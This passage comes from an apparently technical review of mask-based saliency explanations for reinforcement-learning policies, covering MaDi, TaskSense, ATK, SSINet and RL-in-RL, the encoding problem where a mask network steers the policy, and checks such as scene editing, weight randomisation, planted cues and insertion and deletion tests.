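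The comparison may also be unfair to MaDi. As Horsch and colleagues describe it, the input-masked policy had no data augmentation, and MaDi gained almost nothing without augmentation in its own tests. Each value in a MaDi mask depends only on a 7-by-7 patch, so their objection that an input mask depends on the whole image applies to large mask networks but not to MaDi.

The best evidence for this explanation is a set of attention maps. On a new Dodgeball level, the sparse policy attended to the area in front of the player, much as it had during training. The input-masked policy also attended to regions with no apparent relevance. These maps are single examples, and they are coarser than a pixel mask because each token covers a region of the image.

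### Training signals other than reward

A sparsity penalty makes joint masks smaller but can make them collapse. In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) add a mask with such a penalty to DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict its environment and trains on its own predictions. They argue that reward is often too sparse and delayed to stop the penalty from blacking out the image. TaskSense is therefore also trained to predict the agent's action from the change between two masked images. Without this extra task, the mask became diffuse and returns fell.

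With a random photograph behind the body at every step, TaskSense averaged a return of 490 over six tasks, against 397 for DreamerV3. On plain backgrounds it averaged 708, against 777 for DreamerV3. Islam and Huber describe the plain-background results as matching DreamerV3, but on the Walker Run task TaskSense scored 474 against DreamerV3's 724. They acknowledge that the features that best reveal the last action may not be the ones that matter for long-term reward.

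ATK, the keypoint method of Zhang and colleagues, trains its mask by imitation, without reward. Its loss is −log π(a | kept points) plus the sparsity penalty, where a is the action of an expert, either a person or a policy trained in simulation. ATK marks candidate points on one reference image, tracks them through every recording, and learns a probability of keeping each point. The mask keeps the same points throughout the task. *TransMASK* (2026) also learns from demonstrations which parts of a robot's input to keep.

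Policies trained with ATK in simulation controlled a real robot in four tasks, including picking up sushi and turning the hand of a clock. They succeeded in 64% of trials, averaged over changes in object position, background, clutter and lighting. Policies that used camera images or depth images succeeded in 4%, and those that used 3D point clouds in 2%.

Those figures combine the benefit of tracking points with the benefit of choosing them well. A second experiment separates the two and shows that the choice matters. In four kitchen tasks learned from human demonstrations, ATK's points gave an average success rate of 73%, compared with 28% for points chosen by GPT-4, 2% for all the candidate points, and 0% for a random set the same size as ATK's. But ATK also drops points that the tracking software follows poorly, so a point it leaves out may still be important to the task.

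### What a joint mask tells a reader

The dark areas of a joint mask can support a stronger claim than those of a post-hoc mask, which is fitted after the policy has been trained. If a joint input mask is exactly 0 at some pixel, the policy does not receive that pixel when it acts, whereas a frozen policy with a post-hoc mask still receives the whole image in normal use. The jointly trained policy has also learned from masked images, so its training has already included blacked-out regions.

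The claim has limits, because MaDi's sigmoid never reaches 0 and some information always gets through. The mask's shape can also carry information about hidden pixels, although in MaDi only within three pixels. TaskSense computes its mask from the agent's memory of earlier frames, so the mask can't reveal anything about hidden parts of the current one. It also gives the mask to the agent as an extra input channel, which a frozen policy has no input for, so the agent can tell a dimmed pixel from a dark one.

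Bright areas of a mask are less informative, particularly without a sparsity penalty. In the cube-lifting example, the MaDi mask keeps 76% of the image but doesn't show which part of that 76% the agent uses. One way to find out would be to freeze the trained agent and fit an action-matched mask to the images its Masker produces.

Joint training is the better choice when nobody has deployed a policy yet and the developer expects the policy's surroundings to look different from the training images. The main drawback is that it requires a full training run. One MaDi run took up to 36 hours on a single GPU, and Bertoin and colleagues needed about 15 hours for SGQN, compared with 5 for SAC. If a policy is already in use, its replacement also needs testing from scratch.

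A mask learned jointly with a new policy doesn't show what an existing policy uses. This holds even if the new policy is trained to imitate the existing one, because it can learn to produce the same actions from different features. In ATK, an extreme case, the simulated experts can work directly from object positions, without any camera image, so the points ATK selects need not correspond to anything the experts used.

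## Whether a mask that preserves return explains the policy

Suppose a car earns 100 per episode on full images and 99 when a mask hides everything except the white line on the right. This shows that the policy can drive on those masked images, but not that it steers by that line on full images, where the network might work differently or use something else that serves equally well. The mask network may also be giving the policy information of its own.

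### Images unlike any in training

A mask that keeps 2% of a Duckietown frame leaves the policy with an image that is 98% black. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen distinguish changing only the pixels from changing the game's state and letting the game draw the result. Masking changes only the pixels, and no arrangement of road and obstacles would produce the masked image, so the policy was never trained to respond to it. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) make the same criticism of mask networks that hide parts of an image from an unmodified classifier.

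*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) studied four agents that choose actions by estimating Q-values. It covered whole frames with black or random noise, and the agents sometimes gave the covered frame a higher value than the real one.

A mask that preserves return can leave out inputs the policy uses, or keep inputs it doesn't steer by. On a straight, empty road, the policy steers straight. If it also steers straight on a black image, the best mask for that frame is blank, even if the policy is steering by both lane lines. A black sky, on the other hand, might make the policy brake because the sky was always bright in training. The mask would then keep the sky, and the heat map would make it look as if the car navigates by the sky.

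The best reply is that a policy which completes whole episodes on masked images must be handling them reasonably well. Its action on one frame of straight road could match its unmasked action by luck, but this is very unlikely to happen across 500 frames that include bends. A preserved return is therefore better evidence than a lost one, which the black pixels themselves might cause. I would accept this reply, but only as support for the view that the visible pixels are enough to drive by.

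A mask that preserves return doesn't show that each visible pixel matters in normal driving, so the sky example still applies. Showing that a mask preserves return also requires measuring the frozen policy's masked returns over full episodes. Shi and colleagues did this for SSINet. The evidence for RL-in-RL is weaker because its training never includes two masked decisions in a row and its published Atari returns may come from retrained policies.

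### The mask network can steer the policy

Because the mask network receives the full image, it can predict the policy's action and then show as few pixels as possible to produce that action.

Suppose a policy has to turn left or right at a fork. A large sign has an arrow pointing the correct way, and a white post stands on each side of the road. The policy computes a score. The arrow adds 4 if it points right and subtracts 4 if it points left, the right post adds 2, and the left post subtracts 2. The policy turns right if the score is positive and left if it is negative.

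| Arrow | Visible to the policy | Score | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Everything | 4 + 2 − 2 = 4 | Right |
| Right | Right post only | 2 | Right |
| Left | Everything | −4 + 2 − 2 = −4 | Left |
| Left | Left post only | −2 | Left |

If the sign covers 5% of the image and each post covers 1%, the sparsity penalty favours showing a post instead of the sign. The choice of post conveys the arrow's direction to the policy without showing any of the arrow's pixels, so every turn is still correct and the return is unchanged. The heat map highlights the right post before every right turn, but on full images the posts' contributions cancel and the arrow determines the turn. Removing the right post wouldn't stop a right turn, since the score would still be 4 − 2 = 2.

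Jethani and colleagues call this encoding the prediction. Their examples include L2X, which jointly trains one network to select features and a second to classify from them. L2X identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel. One pixel contains very little information, but the first network can encode the digit it recognised in the pixel's position. They prove that when the input fully determines the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution for this kind of method never selects more than one feature.

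They also prove that such methods leave out features whose only role is to determine which other features matter. For a patient with chest pain, a blood test for heart injury may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts the risk of death. The selector can use the blood test to choose between them without highlighting the test itself. The mask omits the arrow at the fork in much the same way.

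These proofs assume that the second network trains alongside the selector and can learn its code. A frozen policy can't learn a code, so a mask network can only exploit responses the policy already has, like the fork policy's response to a lone post. But the mask networks in SSINet and RL-in-RL share the policy's encoder and learn from its gradients, which makes such responses easier to find. The best mask in the earlier left-right example also steered the policy mildly, by hiding a feature that favoured the other action.

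Jethani and colleagues propose a test for encoding called EVAL-X. They train a separate evaluator on inputs with each feature hidden at random with probability one half, so that what is hidden carries no information about the answer. At the fork, such an evaluator could be trained to predict the policy's turn. The right post is present before both left and right turns, so an evaluator given only that post could do no better than guess. If its accuracy were 50% while the frozen policy made the correct turn every time, this would show that the mask was steering the policy.

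Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film review classifications that select words by how strongly they are associated with the predicted label, without otherwise using the model. EVAL-X did not flag these explanations at any length from 10 to 100 tokens.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a general definition of encoding, based on conditional dependence, in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes if the choice of which values to show still helps to predict the answer once those values are known. The right post looks the same before every turn, but the fact that the mask shows it helps to predict the turn. Puli and colleagues prove that neither EVAL-X nor ROAR, which retrains a model on the masked inputs, ranks explanations without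 encoding above those with it. Their own score, STRIPE-X, does. They also found that a language model's explanations of sentiment labels encoded the answer even when the prompt asked for explanations that didn't.

### Masked policies that beat the original

SSINet's results give reason for caution about treating a mask that preserves return as an explanation of the policy. Shi and colleagues trained the driving policy on one Duckietown map and tested it on ten, for 15 episodes each. On nine of the ten maps, the frozen policy earned more on masked images than on full ones. They conclude that the masks keep the information relevant to the task and filter out the rest. Elsewhere, they blame the background for the worse driving of policies trained with two other algorithms.

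The masks quite plausibly removed distractions, especially on maps the policy had never trained on. If so, they are incomplete explanations of the policy. Like the red billboard, a background that lowers the return must be changing the policy's actions, yet the masks leave it out.

SSINet's loss should discourage this, because it penalises any change of action. However, training had not kept the masked actions close to the original ones on the new maps. The gain could also come from the mask network steering the car, or from a black background that happens to shift the car's speed or steering in a helpful direction.

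Tests in the simulator could settle much of this. The ten maps are five routes, each in a plain version and a city version with trees, trucks and houses. If the background distracts the policy, masking should help more in the city versions, and deleting the houses from the simulator should help about as much as masking them. (The one map where masking lowered the return is a city map, though the mask may have failed there.) Another test would replace the mask network with a fixed rule that keeps the lane lines and hides everything else. If the frozen policy drove as well with this rule as with the learned mask, steering by the mask network could not be the reason for the gain.

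### Features that can replace each other

A set of features is *sufficient* if the policy keeps its return when it receives only those features. A feature is *necessary* if hiding it alone lowers the return. Consider a policy that can hold its lane by either the right white line or the yellow line:

| Visible lines | Return |
|---|---|
| Both | 100 |
| White only | 100 |
| Yellow only | 100 |
| Neither | 20 |

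Either line alone is enough to preserve the return, so the sparsity penalty rules out showing both. If the white line covers 2% of the image and the yellow line 1.5%, the best mask shows only the yellow one, because it is thinner. If they covered the same area, the choice would probably depend on the mask network's initial weights. The heat map would be the same whether the policy normally steered by both lines, by the yellow line alone, or by the white line, using the yellow one only when the white one was missing.

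Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, train masks together with an agent and explicitly aim to make the masks sufficient. They distinguish sufficiency for reward, where the masked state predicts the reward as well as the full state does, from sufficiency for choosing actions. They also want each mask to keep the least information that is sufficient. Even this requirement doesn't determine a single mask here, because both lines give the car's position equally well.

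One sufficient set is enough for some purposes, such as choosing where to point a cheaper camera. To find other sufficient sets, one could train a second mask that is not allowed to use the pixels in the first. Another option is to train a mask that hides as little as possible while destroying the return, a goal that Fong and Vedaldi pursued for image classifiers. Such a mask has to hide part of every sufficient set. In the example, it would have to hide both lines, because leaving either one visible preserves the return. Unfamiliar images are the biggest problem for this kind of mask, because black patches may ruin the driving whatever they cover.

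For the policy that Yang and colleagues studied, the lane-removal experiments suggest that the right white line is necessary and the yellow line is not.

### Changing the scene

None of these masks would show how a policy combines two lines when both are visible, but moving the yellow line a few centimetres in the simulator could. If the car's position in the lane didn't change, the policy would be using the yellow line at most as a backup. If the car shifted by half as much as the line, the policy would be averaging the two. The result doesn't depend on black patches or a mask network, because the policy always receives a complete image of a road.

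Atrey and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment. Only 3 of the 46 published claims in their survey came with any further experimental evidence. They tested three hypotheses drawn from saliency maps, using a version of the Atari games in which they could set the position of every object.

In Breakout, saliency maps often highlight a gap in the bricks, which researchers have taken to mean that the agent aims for the gap. If so, the highlight should move with the gap. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other. Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore it, so the highlight depended heavily on where the gap was.

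In Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. These changes lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the score changed over time in nearly the same way in each case. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.27. They also expected enemies to be more salient when closer to the player, but found almost no relationship between distance and saliency.

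At the fork, this test would show that the policy steers by the arrow, even though the mask leaves it out. Reversing the arrow reverses the turn, while removing the highlighted post has no effect. However, a road without its right line is also unfamiliar to the policy, which may explain some of the fall in return that Yang and colleagues measured. Moving a line slightly would change the scene less. An edit can also alter more than the researcher intended. For example, moving a truck can uncover a lane marking behind it.

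### Randomising the policy's weights

A map that explains a trained policy should change when random numbers replace the policy's weights. Huber and colleagues randomised their agents one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after on 1,000 frames from each game. They tested five methods that work by altering the image. Four depended clearly on the output layer, but the patch-blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues did not, because it adds up the changes in all the outputs. This weakness largely disappeared when Huber and colleagues measured only the change in the chosen action's output.

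Applying this test fairly to a mask network requires training a new mask for each randomised policy. The mask network in SSINet and RL-in-RL uses the policy's encoder but not its last layers, so randomising only those layers and rerunning the finished mask network would produce exactly the same mask and prove nothing. If the right white line still stood out in the newly trained masks, the mask would be reflecting the environment or the decoder's tendency to pick out sharp edges, rather than what the policy had learned.

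Similar outlines alone would not count as a failure. LIME, one of the five methods, divides each frame into the same regions regardless of the weights, and Huber and colleagues think this is why one similarity measure stayed high for it. A mask network that traces object outlines could produce the same effect.

### Planting a known cue

In most of these checks, nobody knows in advance which parts of the input the policy uses. To avoid this problem, Greydanus and colleagues built agents for which they did know. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame, showing the action an expert agent considered best, and trained agents to predict the expert's choice. They trained control agents the same way but with random hints. After 3 million frames, both kinds scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

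The saliency maps distinguished the control agent from the other agent in all three games. In a survey of 31 students, 36% picked the control agent as more robust after watching plain videos, and 58% did so after watching the same videos with saliency maps.

One-step reward matching would probably fail this test in Atari, because the rewards are too sparse to stop the mask from hiding the hints. Duckietown would be a better setting. One could add a coloured patch that indicates the correct steering angle, and train a policy until it drives badly whenever the patch shows the wrong angle. A reward-matched mask should keep the patch for that policy and drop it for a control policy. A second patch that shifted the steering without affecting the reward would distinguish matching reward from matching actions, because an action-matched mask with a small enough penalty should keep it and a reward-matched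 mask should not.

Huber and colleagues doubt that artificial features carry over easily from classifiers to reinforcement learning, because it is unclear how such features should affect long-term decisions. The hint pixels largely avoid this problem because training determines what they mean.

### Insertion and deletion

In their insertion tests, Huber and colleagues uncovered 84 of the 7,056 pixels at a time, most important first, and recorded the Q-value of the chosen action, divided by its value on the complete frame. They repeated this with two coverings, black and random noise. The results for Pac-Man show how much the covering matters:

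| Saliency map | Insertion into black | Insertion into noise |
|---|---|---|
| Made by covering patches with black | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Made by covering patches with grey | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Both occlusion maps do very well in one column and worse than a random map in the other. A score of about 3 means partly covered frames had, on average, three times the value of the complete frame, so these agents were responding oddly to them. A mask trained with a black fill would have an unfair advantage in a test that also used black.

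The return is the natural quantity to record for a reward-trained mask, but this means the test takes a lot of compute. One curve with 84 steps and 100 episodes per step takes 8,400 episodes, though ten steps might be enough.

Insertion would not detect the steering at the fork, because restoring the right post first immediately produces the right turn. Deletion would give the mask a poor score, because the car still turns right without the post. A mask that does well on insertion and badly on deletion may therefore be steering the policy, but a mask that shows one of two interchangeable lane lines has the same pattern of scores.

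Zuo and colleagues ran both tests on VisionMask in 2025, but VisionMask is trained by action matching rather than from reward. Among masks trained from reward, FEX has been evaluated with deletion tests on image classifiers, and StateMask with its replay test. Yang and colleagues report only one of the checks below for RL-in-RL.

| Check | Reported for RL-in-RL | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the scene | Yes, by removing one lane line at a time | Interchangeable features, unless several change together |
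| Randomising the policy's weights | No | Steering by the mask network |
| Planting a known cue | No | Errors about features other than the cue |
| Insertion and deletion | No | Steering, if only insertion is used |
| An evaluator trained on random masks | No | Encodings that also fool the evaluator |
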